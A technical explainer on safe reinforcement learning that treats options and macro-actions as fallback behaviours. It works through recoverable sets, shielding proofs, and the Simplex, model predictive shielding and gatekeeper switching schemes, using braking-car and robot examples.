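# Options and Macro-Actions as Conservative Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning

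## Options, macro-actions and the meanings of a conservative policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its basic theory deals with single actions, one per time step, but safe behaviour rarely takes only one step. A car whose camera fails has to brake to a standstill, a drone with a low battery has to fly home, and either manoeuvre can take hundreds of control steps. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) formally described such behaviours, which they called options, by where they may start, what they do and when they end.

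"Conservative" has at least four meanings in reinforcement learning, and a policy can be conservative in one sense but not in another. An option that seems to make an agent conservative may therefore do so in only some of these senses.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. On every time step the agent observes the state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For example, the state of a braking car has to include its speed, because position alone does not predict the next position.

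A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability for each action. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, and the agent's objective is to make the expected return as large as possible. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delay of ten steps cuts the weight of a reward to about a third. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and it obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

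$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads.

### The three parts of an option

Sutton and colleagues define an option as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The intra-option policy $\pi$ selects actions while the option runs. The termination condition $\beta(s)$ gives the probability that the option ends on reaching state $s$. When an option ends, a policy over options picks the next one. A single action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so the same policy can choose among single actions and longer options.

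The 1999 options framework's example of a robot docking with its battery charger is already close to a safety device. A hand-written docking controller works only when the charger is within sight, so the initiation set $I$ contains just those states. The termination condition $\beta$ equals 1 when the robot has docked or strayed outside $I$. The option therefore stops as soon as the robot leaves the region for which the engineer wrote the controller. A timeout depends on how long the option has been running, but $\beta$ depends only on the current state. For such cases, the framework also allows semi-Markov options, whose policy and termination may depend on everything since the option began.

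Later work often omits parts of the triple. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, that many methods let every option start anywhere or end after a fixed number of steps. This is convenient and harmless for a game-playing agent. But a fallback option is meant to bring the agent to safety and keep it there, and these simplifications remove the information about where it works.

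### Macro-actions and feedback

A macro-action, in the narrow sense, is a fixed sequence of actions that the agent carries out without observing the states in between. Usage varies. *MA-RLHF* (2024), on training language models with human feedback, treats "macro actions" and "options" as synonyms and defines them by an initiation set, a policy and a termination condition. *MAGIC* (2020), on planning with incomplete information, counts options as a more sophisticated kind of macro-action. Sutton and colleagues used "macro-actions" in earlier work, then introduced "options" to avoid the confusion. The narrow sense is the useful one for safety because it distinguishes macro-actions from other options by their lack of feedback.

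A small example shows how much that can matter. A delivery robot stands in a corridor. Its charging dock is two cells ahead, through a doorway on the right. One cell ahead, also on the right, is an open stairwell. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 2/3, and otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays put. (The 2/3 comes from a grid of four rooms in the 1999 paper, where a failed move pushes the agent in a different direction.)

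The macro-action "forward, forward, right" docks the robot if all three moves succeed, which happens with probability $(2/3)^3 = 8/27$, about 30%. If exactly one of the forward moves fails, which has probability $4/9$, the robot is beside the stairwell when it turns right. The turn succeeds with probability $2/3$, so the robot falls down the stairs with probability $4/9 \cdot 2/3 = 8/27$. Otherwise, with probability $11/27$, it ends up somewhere in the corridor.

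An option with the same purpose has the three corridor cells as its initiation set and terminates at the dock. Its policy is to move forward unless the dock is on the right, in which case it turns right. A slip only delays the robot, which takes 4.5 steps on average and never enters the stairwell, provided its position sensor works. If the sensor confuses the two doorways, the option fails much as the macro-action does. A designer who expects sensors to fail may prefer a short fixed sequence, such as full braking for a set time, which needs no sensing once it has begun.

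Macro-actions lose little in deterministic environments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Macro-Actions*, Durugkar, Dernbach and colleagues (2016) added short action sequences to an agent that plays Atari games in a deterministic set-up. In Boxing, agents with three-action macros, drawn from the sequences the agent used most often, averaged 91 points, against 77 for an agent with twice as much training but no macros. In Breakout, the agent without macros scored higher, 260 to 229. They note that an agent with macros may settle on a worse policy because it skips decisions in the states it passes through.

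Robotics has since returned to open-loop execution under the name of action chunking. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, train a policy that outputs several consecutive actions and runs them without feedback, which they describe as a special case of hierarchical reinforcement learning. It speeds up learning on long tasks with rare rewards. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, studied robots that learn by imitating demonstrations, some of which run half a second to a second of actions without feedback. They argue that this mainly compensates for policies having too short a record of past observations. In their experiments, policies with a long enough record did best when they replanned most often. They measured task success and not accidents, so this is only indirect evidence about safety, but a robot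 that doesn't use its camera for half a second can't react to a hand that enters its path during that time.

### Decisions that last a random number of steps

In an MDP, the agent makes a decision at every time step. With options, it chooses an option and follows it for an unpredictable number of steps before choosing again. A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) models this by treating both the next state and the time until the next decision as random. Sutton and colleagues proved that any MDP with a fixed set of options forms an SMDP if the agent runs each option until it terminates. Standard planning and learning methods therefore also apply to options.

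The discount needs one change. If an option lasts $k$ steps, the next decision lies $k$ steps in the future, so its value shrinks by $\gamma^k$ and not by $\gamma$. For an agent that chooses the best available option each time, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s) = \max_{o}\Big[\,r(s,o) + \sum_{s'}\sum_{k} \gamma^{k}\,P(s',k \mid s,o)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here $r(s,o)$ is the expected discounted reward during the option, and $P(s',k \mid s,o)$ is the probability that the option ends in $s'$ after $k$ steps. The maximum runs over the options whose initiation sets contain $s$.

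The corridor gives one line of this equation. Let every step cost 1 point, let the dock have value 20, let a fall end the run with value −100, and take $\gamma = 0.9$. The careful docking option lasts three steps with probability $8/27$, four steps with the same probability, five steps with probability $16/81$, and so on. Averaging $0.9^k$ over these durations gives 0.630, and the step costs come to −3.70 after discounting. Hence

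$$Q(\text{start}, \text{careful docking}) = -3.70 + 0.630 \times 20 = 8.89$$

where $Q(s,o)$ is the bracket in the Bellman equation for option $o$. Discounting the dock only once, as if docking were a single action, would value it at 18 and make slow options look far too good.

The macro-action always lasts three steps, so its discount is $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and its discounted step rewards sum to −2.71. The states in which it can end have an average value of −18.60, assuming that a robot still in the corridor switches to careful docking. The macro-action's total is therefore $-2.71 + 0.729 \times (-18.60) = -16.27$. Careful docking has the highest value, 8.89, so the agent chooses it.

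Planning over options can be much faster than planning over actions. In the four-room grid, Sutton and colleagues gave the planner options for walking to each doorway. When the goal was a doorway, two rounds of calculation produced accurate values in every room, while planning with single moves had spread accurate values by only two cells. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the planner could not reach it using the doorway options alone. In general, the best policy over a restricted set of options is at most as good as the best policy over all actions. A designer who lets an agent use only vetted options deliberately accepts this possible loss.

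A semi-Markov model of an option can miss unsafe behavior because it includes only the final state, the duration and the accumulated reward, not the states in between. Two options that match on all three are identical in this model, even if one of them crosses a forbidden room. The crossing affects the choice between them only if the designer assigns it a numerical penalty.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

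The obvious number is a penalty in the reward, like the −100 for a fall. Suppose the robot has one more option, a dash along the edge of the stairwell, which takes a single step and ends at the dock with probability 0.98 and down the stairs with probability 0.02. Its value is $-1 + 0.9 \times (0.98 \times 20 - 0.02 \times 100) = 14.84$, well above 8.89, so an agent that maximises reward will dash. If the designer raises the penalty above about 430 points, the agent will choose the other option instead. But the designer has to work out the value of both options to find that threshold, and it changes whenever the value of the dock does.

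A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two quantities apart. It adds a cost function $c$ and a budget $d$ to the MDP, and the task becomes

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected discounted reward and $J_c$ the expected discounted cost. A problem can have several costs with a budget each, as in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022). The usual way to solve it, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises, subtracts $\lambda(J_c - d)$ from the reward and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ during training. In effect the algorithm searches for the penalty itself: $\lambda$ rises while the policy overspends and falls when there is budget to spare.

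Let the cost be 1 for entering the stairwell and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then 0.02 for the dash and 0 for careful docking. A budget of 0.01 rules out always dashing but allows the robot to toss a fair coin and dash on heads, because the expected cost is then exactly 0.01. Discounting loosens the constraint further, since with $\gamma = 0.9$ a fall on the fiftieth step adds only about 0.006 to the total.

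*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter version, in which the accumulated cost must stay under the threshold with probability 1. The coin-tossing robot fails because one run in a hundred ends at the bottom of the stairs. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the same certainty during training, and distinguishes limits on accumulated cost, limits on which states the agent may visit, and limits that apply at every step.

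### Four meanings of "conservative"

In the strictest sense, a conservative policy never leaves the safe set, the states that break no safety rule. Careful docking meets this standard, but the dash fails it because of its 2% risk, regardless of the gain. Checking only the current state is not enough to enforce the standard, because a robot rolling at full speed towards the stairs is still in the safe set but may already be unable to avoid falling. An option can provide a complete behaviour that leads back to safety, along with its recoverable set, the states from which that behaviour still works.

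Staying within a cost budget is a weaker demand, and often the only realistic one where no behaviour is entirely free of risk. The budget limits average cost, as the coin toss shows, and is only as meaningful as the chosen cost function and threshold. A designer can assign an option a share of the budget, so that the agent compares expected costs before it commits to many steps.

Safe policy improvement requires a new policy to do no worse than the one already in use. Researchers usually require this with high confidence, because they have to estimate the new policy's performance from limited data. A policy can meet this standard without being safe in absolute terms. If the old robot always dashed, a new robot that always dashes also passes, and it still falls down the stairs in one run out of fifty. A robot that parks in the corridor forever never falls and incurs no safety cost, but it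 fails the standard. It loses a point per step, so its value is −10, far below the 14.84 of the robot it replaced. The old policy can be made into an option that the agent runs wherever it has little evidence for something new.

The last meaning is that the policy changes the world little. Change is measured against a default, such as what would have happened had the agent done nothing, and it is hard to choose that default policy and to measure the distance from it. A robot that bolts a steel plate over the stairwell could satisfy the other three standards and still have altered the building without being asked. An option can help with a termination condition that is met only after the agent has put back whatever it moved.

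## Writing a safe fallback as an option

The simplest way to protect an agent is to check each action just before the agent takes it and replace any that would cause an accident, but this check comes too late for an agent with momentum.

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 30 m away, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. A car with speed $v$ and braking deceleration $b$ travels $v^2/(2b)$ before it stops, which here is $400/10 = 40$ m, so braking can no longer prevent a collision. Suppose the controller picks a new action every half-second. A check of the next half-second finds no collision, because the car covers only 10 m in that time. If the car brakes fully at once, it hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \cdot 5 \cdot 30} = 10$ m/s. If it keeps its speed for the next half-second and then brakes fully, it hits at about 14 m/s.

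The controller also has no single safe action to substitute. Half a second of full braking only slows the car to 17.5 m/s, and it helps because more braking follows, for four seconds in all. If the safe action were "stay at rest", the car could never set off. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) makes this point about robots in general. A fallback that can only hold a robot at rest protects only states of rest, so a robot that has to stay protected can never move unless the fallback can also bring it back to rest.

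### Braking as an option

The state of the car is its gap $g$ and its speed $v$. Let $g$ be the distance to a line just in front of the obstacle, so that a gap of zero is still safe. The fallback option then has these parts:

- The initiation set is $I = \{(g,v) : v^2/(2b) \le g\}$, every state with enough room to stop.
- The intra-option policy is full braking, whatever the state.
- The termination condition is $\beta = 1$ when $v = 0$, and $\beta = 0$ otherwise.

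The car can start this option from at least 40 m away at 20 m/s, or at least 10 m away at 10 m/s. $I$ also includes states where the car is stopped, so the agent can choose the option again and keep the brakes on.

Other researchers have written recovery behaviour as an option, and their options differ most in the initiation set. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) describes its method as a task option and a recovery option. The recovery option starts in states where the agent already violates at least one constraint, and it ends when the agent violates none. This suits violations the agent can repair, such as drifting out of a lane. But if the constraint were "no collisions", the car would start braking only after a crash, and if it were "keep at least the stopping distance", the car would start braking just after it had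 become too close to stop in time.

*LISPR* (2020), which reuses an old policy in a new task, defines a recovery option that can start in every state outside the main option's initiation set. The recovery option is meant for task success rather than safety, and its initiation set covers the states where the agent needs help, including those where the option might fail. *Efficient Recovery Learning using Model Predictive Meta-Reasoning* (2022) comes closer to the car's initiation set by giving each robot skill a function that estimates the skill's probability of success from each state.

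A designer might still want the car to brake at 30 m, because hitting an obstacle at 10 m/s is better than hitting it at 20 m/s. But braking there can't prevent the collision, so it's best to keep such states out of the initiation set and handle them separately.

### Safe, terminal and recoverable states

The car's initiation set came from a formula for stopping distance. The general version needs three sets. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods that rely on a fallback, defines them in continuous time. In the discrete-time version below, $N(s,a)$ is the set of all states that could follow action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi_f$ is the fallback's policy.

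The safe set $S_{\text{safe}}$ contains the states that break no safety rule. For the car, these are all states with $g \ge 0$, including the one with a gap of 30 m and a speed of 20 m/s.

The terminal safe set $S_{\text{term}}$ is a part of the safe set in which the fallback can keep the agent indefinitely:

$$s \in S_{\text{term}} \;\Rightarrow\; N(s, \pi_f(s)) \subseteq S_{\text{term}}$$

For the car, this is every standing state with $g \ge 0$, since a stationary car with its brakes on stays where it is. Bastani's examples for other machines include a walking robot standing upright and a quadcopter hovering in place.

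The recoverable set $S_{\text{rec}}$ contains the states from which the fallback reaches the terminal safe set without leaving the safe set. It can be built backwards from the terminal safe set:

$$R_0 = S_{\text{term}}, \qquad R_{k+1} = R_k \cup \{\, s \in S_{\text{safe}} : N(s,\pi_f(s)) \subseteq R_k \,\}$$

$R_k$ is the set of states from which the fallback needs at most $k$ steps to end safely, however the environment's randomness turns out, and $S_{\text{rec}}$ is the union of all the $R_k$. With half-second steps, full braking slows the car by 2.5 m/s per step, so the car at 20 m/s needs eight steps to stop, and it is in $R_8$ if the gap is at least 40 m. The recoverable set is exactly $\{v^2/(2b) \le g\}$, the initiation set of the braking option. In general, a fallback option's initiation set should be its recoverable set, because those are the states from which the option is sure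 to end safely.

A computer usually has no formula for the recoverable set, so it simulates the fallback from the current state and checks whether the path reaches the terminal safe set in time. If it simulates only four half-second steps, it can confirm recoverability only up to 10 m/s, so the car has to drive slowly. Bastani notes that the check can also safely report "not recoverable" if it runs out of time.

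### The basic rule and why it works

At every step, the agent works out which states the task policy's next action could lead to. If all of them are recoverable, it lets the task policy act. Otherwise it runs the fallback.

An agent that starts in the recoverable set and follows this rule never leaves the safe set. The proof is by induction on the time step. The agent is in $S_{\text{rec}}$ at step 0 by assumption. Suppose it is in $S_{\text{rec}}$ at step $t$. There are three cases:

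- The task policy acts. The rule permits this only if every possible next state is in $S_{\text{rec}}$, so the agent is in $S_{\text{rec}}$ at step $t+1$.
- The fallback acts and the agent is in $S_{\text{term}}$. The fallback keeps it there, and $S_{\text{term}}$ is part of $S_{\text{rec}}$.
- The fallback acts and the agent is outside $S_{\text{term}}$. Let $k \ge 1$ be the smallest number for which the state is in $R_k$. By the definition of $R_k$, every possible next state is in $R_{k-1}$, which is part of $S_{\text{rec}}$.

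So the agent is in $S_{\text{rec}}$ at every step, and $S_{\text{rec}}$ lies inside $S_{\text{safe}}$.

The proof assumes nothing about the task policy, which can be an opaque neural network. If the recoverability check wrongly rejects a recoverable state, the agent loses some time, but if it wrongly accepts an unrecoverable one, the proof fails. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) likewise requires that any method for verifying actions err only by rejecting safe ones. It proves by a similar induction that a system starting in a verified state always has a sequence of verified actions available. It also gives a practical reason to use a fixed fallback. An agent could replace an unsafe action with any verified one, but in complex, time-critical situations it has no time to work out the whole set of verified actions, so a ready-made fallback is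 the only feasible replacement.

The car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. At a gap of 60 m, another half-second at that speed would leave 50 m, so the task policy may act. At 45 m, the same action would leave 35 m, so the fallback takes over. The car brakes for four seconds, covers 40 m and stops with 5 m left.

The spare 5 m comes from the length of the decision step. The car covers 10 m between decisions, so it may have to brake almost 10 m earlier than a driver with perfect timing. With a decision every tenth of a second, it would brake at most 2 m early.

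The 5 m figure also depends on the braking option running until the car stops. If the agent instead applies the rule again at every step, the task policy can regain control earlier. For example, after two seconds of braking the car is moving at 10 m/s with a gap of 15 m. Holding that speed for half a second would leave 10 m, exactly the distance the car needs to stop, so the rule permits it. The proof covers both versions, but they lead to different switching algorithms.

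### What the proof assumes

The most obvious assumption is that the model is correct. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop, and if it starts braking at 45 m it hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. The engineer therefore has to define the initiation set using the weakest braking the car might have. Krasowski and colleagues call a model "conformant" if it covers everything the real system might do that matters for safety. The model can be much simpler than reality as long as any errors overestimate the danger. The paper concludes that provably safe methods can't be applied without such a model.

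The model also has to put a bound on disturbances. Suppose a slope or a tailwind can carry the car up to half a metre further than planned in every step. Stopping from 20 m/s takes eight steps, so the car needs 44 m. At a gap of 54 m, another half-second at speed could leave only 43.5 m, so the car has to brake, although the undisturbed calculation would have let it continue. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) applies this idea to general systems. It plans the fallback's path $\bar{x}(t)$, estimates the set $B(t)$ of possible deviations from that path at each step, and accepts a state only if

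$$\bar{x}(t) \in S_{\text{safe}} \ominus B(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

where $S_{\text{safe}} \ominus B(t)$ is the safe set shrunk so far that no deviation in $B(t)$ can carry the agent out of it. If the deviations have no upper limit, the shrunken set is empty and nothing is recoverable.

The agent also has to know which state it is in. If the sensor reads 45 m with an error of up to 3 m, the agent has to apply the rule as if the gap were 42 m. Complete sensor failure is a harder problem, but braking handles it well because only the decision to start braking depends on the gap. An agent that has followed the rule is in the recoverable set when its camera fails, so it can brake immediately and stop in time, provided it notices the failure and nothing new enters the road.

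*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) discusses a delivery drone that lands when its camera becomes unreliable. If the drone descends straight down, it may land in trees or on a road, because it can no longer rely on the camera to see them. The paper therefore defines a recovery set as a set of states in which a policy can keep the drone safe using only the sensors that still work. A drone on the ground in a field with its motors off is in such a set. The controller adjusts the drone's ordinary flight so that it can always reach a recovery set without the camera, and a separate monitor determines when the camera has become unreliable.

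In one simulation, an aircraft taxiing down a runway estimated its position from camera images, using a neural network trained only on clear mornings. When rain began 20 seconds into each run, all 20 simulated aircraft ran off the runway. The designer has to choose how much camera error to treat as normal. Allowing for large errors makes the aircraft cautious all the time, while allowing only for small ones triggers the fallback often.

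Finally, the terminal state has to stay safe. A car stopped behind a stationary obstacle is safe if the road is otherwise empty, but a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is not. According to Krasowski and colleagues, engineers often weaken the definition of safety so that unavoidable collisions caused by others don't count. Under that definition, a car that stops in its lane and is hit by a lorry can still count as safe. It is often better to give the agent a safer place to go.

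### Several fallback options

If an agent has several fallback options, each with its own recoverable set, it can use all of them. The combined recoverable set is the union:

$$S_{\text{rec}} = \bigcup_i S_{\text{rec}}^{(i)}$$

The proof is nearly the same. A state in the union belongs to the recoverable set of at least one fallback $i$, and running that fallback keeps the agent in that set.

A car can swerve as well as brake. Suppose it has to move 2 m sideways to clear the obstacle and can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s². This takes $\sqrt{2 \cdot 2/4} = 1$ second, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 20 m. A real car needs somewhat more distance because it has to turn first. The state that seemed unrecoverable at the beginning, 30 m at 20 m/s, is therefore recoverable if the next lane is free. That lane also has to stay clear long enough for the car to stop safely, since the car is still moving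 at speed when the swerve ends.

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed and swerving distance roughly in proportion to it, so swerving takes less distance above a certain speed, which is 10 m/s with the numbers here. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki, 2020) compares the two for a more realistic car model and gentle manoeuvres. With comfortable braking of 2 m/s², swerving needed less distance than braking above about 8 m/s. With braking of 3 and 4 m/s², swerving allowed a shorter following distance only above 11.4 and 14.6 m/s respectively. Allowing both manoeuvres shortened the distance that cars have to keep from one another by up to 42%, assuming that all cars follow the same rules and that an adjacent lane or hard shoulder is free.

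*Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger library on a simulated hospital delivery robot. Stretchers as wide as the corridor came towards the robot at 3.0 m/s, slightly above its top speed of 2.85 m/s. Stopping left the robot in their path, and reversing only delayed the encounter. The library held the task policy, stopping, reversing, twelve evasive directions, and manoeuvres the robot generated along the way for entering nearby rooms. Every manoeuvre that passed a 7.2-second simulation was a candidate. In 100 test cases, each with 50 moving people, the robot reached its goal 86% of the time. With the best single-fallback method, in which the fallback was to retrace its route, it reached its goal 14% of the time.

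Part of that difference comes from having the right fallback rather than many, since the methods with a single fallback had no way to enter a room. A large library wasn't enough either. Another method with several fallbacks never succeeded, and a variant of the paper's method with the same library but a different selection rule succeeded in 1% of cases. Both chose the fallback that required the smallest change to the task policy's command, while the successful version chose the one that left the widest range of commands available. The paper reports that making the smallest change now often leads to tighter restrictions, and so to situations with no permissible command.

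The 86% result also lacks the guarantee that the induction gives. A 7.2-second simulation shows only that a manoeuvre is safe for those 7.2 seconds, unless the manoeuvre ends in a terminal safe set. Kim and colleagues recover a guarantee for all later times when every member of the library leads to such a set and the model and constraints don't change.

They also prove a condition that guarantees a library contains a safe manoeuvre. Suppose some manoeuvre, in the library or not, clears every obstacle by 1 m. If every possible manoeuvre has one in the library that always stays less than 1 m from it, then at least one member of the library is safe. The smaller the clearance, the more closely spaced the library's manoeuvres must be. The theorem guarantees only that a safe member exists, so the robot still has to simulate the candidates to find it.

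Several fallbacks can also be tried in order. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes such a sequence for robots that have no acceptable action left. The robot first tries a braking manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance, then reverses along its recent path to the last state with acceptable actions, then searches for a new plan among more candidates, and finally asks a human to take over. If the braking manoeuvre is available everywhere, the later steps mostly serve to get a stopped robot moving again. Under the proposal, developers would report how often robots reach each step alongside the collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is of no use.

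### When safety holds only with a probability

Suppose full braking works as calculated 99% of the time, and otherwise the car meets a patch of ice. Then no moving car is certain to be recoverable, so the strict rule requires the car to stay parked. The usual remedy is to accept a state if the fallback succeeds from it with a high enough probability. This probability is the fallback's option safety, the chance that it breaks no safety rule from start to end. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a model that estimates its own uncertainty, and lets the task policy act only in states that count as recoverable up to a small error. *RECREG* (2026) trains the fallback to make the set of permitted actions as large as a given risk budget allows.

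However, the induction no longer works. A car may start braking in a state with a 99% chance of success and find itself on ice a second later, where the chance is 50%. So the fallback can lead out of the set of acceptable states, which was impossible before. Small risks also add up. If each emergency stop fails independently with probability 1%, the chance of at least one failure in a hundred stops is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%. Sinha and colleagues therefore limit the risk over a whole run, requiring that the system break no constraint up to a fixed time limit with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

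When the limit on risk applies to the whole run, the current state is no longer enough to decide what the agent may do. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three risky places in a row, each with a 10% chance of disaster. The agent can avoid the first two but not the last. Taking one avoidable risk brings the total chance of disaster to 19%, and taking both brings it to 27.1%. With a limit of 20%, the agent may take the risk at the second place only if it avoided the one at the first. An initiation set is a set of states, so a designer who uses one has to include the risk already taken in the state.

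Heck and colleagues also prove that some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a car goes left or right with equal probability, the agent can take an action on either road that always causes a crash, and the limit on the probability of crashing is 50%. A policy that takes this action on only one of the roads meets the limit, but a policy that takes it on both always crashes. The shield must allow or block the action on the road the car took, without knowing what the policy would have done on the other. If it allows the action on both roads, it lets through the policy that always crashes, and if it blocks the action on either road, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. The same problem arises for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, but at a limit of exactly 0, a shield can stop every unsafe policy without interfering with any safe one.

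The compromises differ in what they assume about the paths the run did not take. A pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst, keeps the risk within the limit, but in the experiments it permitted no more than a shield with a limit of zero. An optimistic shield, which assumes the best, blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and doesn't guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. Heck and colleagues propose starting from a zero-risk shield and adding permitted choices one at a time from a log of the agent's behaviour, recalculating the worst-case risk of the whole run before accepting each one. The resulting shields kept the risk within the limit and allowed considerably more than the pessimistic shield, but they can need very large logs, because each log entry covers only one history.

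## Switching between the task policy and the fallback

Even with a fallback that is known to work in certain states, an engineer still has to decide when the agent should use it. Switching too late fails to prevent the accident, while switching too early means the agent keeps recovering from dangers it would never have met. If the dynamics are known, a safety layer can rule out late switches completely, so much of the research has focused on avoiding early ones.

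### The Simplex architecture

Software engineers faced this problem before reinforcement learning researchers did. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller runs alongside a simple one that performs less well but that engineers can prove works. Nobody can verify the complex controller, so decision logic switches to the simple one when the system is about to leave the region from which the simple controller can recover it. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, which carried new flight-control software and a backup controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

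In the language of options, the simple controller is a fallback option and the region is its initiation set. Computing that region in advance is the hard part. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic et al., 2021) notes that the standard tool for general nonlinear systems typically can't handle more than four state variables, because the computation grows exponentially with their number. A realistic car model can have eight. Later methods therefore test only the path the agent is about to take, rather than computing the whole region.

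A rule that simulates only the task policy, and switches to the fallback when the predicted path leaves the safe set, can switch too late. A short lookahead gives too little warning for a fast car, and no fixed length is enough in general. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler et al., 2023) shows this with a tiny system. ("Runtime assurance" is the usual aerospace term for this kind of safety layer.) The task policy moves the system from a safe starting state to a second safe state, from which every available action leads to disaster. A one-step lookahead reaches only the second state, so the rule allows the move. A longer lookahead fails in the same way if the system has more states in between that are still safe but from which disaster is unavoidable.

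The simulation therefore has to include the fallback.

### Model predictive shielding

Bastani's model predictive shielding uses simulation to enforce the rule of staying among recoverable states. At every control interval, the shield simulates one interval of the task policy followed by up to $N$ steps of the fallback. If this path reaches the terminal safe set without leaving the safe set, the task policy acts for one interval. Otherwise, the fallback acts. The computing time per interval grows linearly with $N$.

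Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that has to roll to the right while balancing a pole, with the pole's angle limited to 0.15 radians. The pole rests only when it is exactly upright, and the slightest push topples it. The fallback therefore ends in a feedback controller that keeps correcting the cart, and the terminal safe set is a region around the upright position in which this controller keeps the pole balanced. This region is computed from a polynomial approximation of the cart's dynamics, so the formal guarantee doesn't strictly cover the exact dynamics.

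Without a shield, a neural network trained on 200-step runs kept the pole up in runs of that length. In 1,000-step runs it still moved the cart well, but almost none of the states it visited were safe. The shielded network stayed safe in both settings, though it covered less distance than the unshielded one in the short runs. When the fallback could only hold the pole up, and not bring it back upright first, the shielded network was equally safe but hardly moved the cart.

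Model predictive shielding can also stop an agent that was in no danger. A car travelling at 10 m/s with brakes that slow it at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. Cars may not stop on the crossing 12 to 20 m ahead, which the car's sensors predict will stay clear for 3 seconds. The task policy holds the speed, as most drivers would, and the car passes the far edge in 2 seconds.

Suppose the shield has an interval of half a second. It simulates 5 m at constant speed and then 10 m of braking, which would stop the car at 15 m, on the crossing. So it rejects the task policy and brakes. If the car brakes all the way, it stops at 10 m, 2 m short of the crossing. From a standstill, half a second of driving followed by braking always ends short of the far edge, so the shield would hold the car in front of an empty crossing indefinitely. A shorter interval would only let the car creep closer to the near edge.

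### Searching for a later switch

The gatekeeper algorithm uses the same simulation but doesn't fix the switching time. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) gives its theory. The algorithm builds candidate plans that follow the task policy for a time $T_S$ and then run the fallback. It checks whether each plan stays in the safe set until the fallback reaches the terminal safe set, and keeps the best valid plan. If the aim is to follow the task policy for as long as possible, the best plan is the valid one with the latest switch.

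For the car, a plan that switches after $T_S$ seconds stops at $10 + 10\,T_S$ metres:

| Switch to braking after | Car stops at | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m | yes |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | no |
| 1 s | 20 m | only just |
| 1.5 s | 25 m | yes |
| 2 s | 30 m | yes |

The car must also be off the crossing before the 3 seconds run out. Switching after 2 seconds is fine because the car reaches the far edge just as it begins to brake. If the road beyond is free, gatekeeper lets the car drive on.

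The permitted switching times have a gap between 0.2 and 1 second. A binary search could therefore land in the gap and wrongly conclude that no later switch is valid. The original algorithm starts from the longest time and works down until it finds a valid plan.

Each check covers a finite stretch of time, but the guarantee lasts indefinitely because the fallback keeps the agent in the terminal safe set once a plan reaches it. The agent stores the best valid plan and follows it. At the next update it searches again, and if it finds no new valid plan, it continues with the old one. So if the model is correct, a valid plan at the start is enough to keep the agent safe from then on.

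Under model predictive shielding, the agent can always start the fallback immediately, whereas under gatekeeper it always has a valid plan, which may involve waiting. Half a second into the drive, the car is 7 m from the crossing and needs 10 m to stop, so braking at once would leave it standing on the crossing. The plan gatekeeper has stored is to drive on and brake later. This plan is a semi-Markov option, because its behaviour depends on how long it has been running.

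What the filter does after a failed search matters in this position. In the gatekeeper pseudocode in Kim and colleagues' review of fallback-based filters, every new search first sets the switching time to zero, so a failed search starts the fallback at once. If nothing unexpected has happened, the search can't fail, because the rest of the old plan is among the candidates. But if the road beyond the crossing has suddenly filled up, the search can fail, and the car would then brake to a stop on the crossing.

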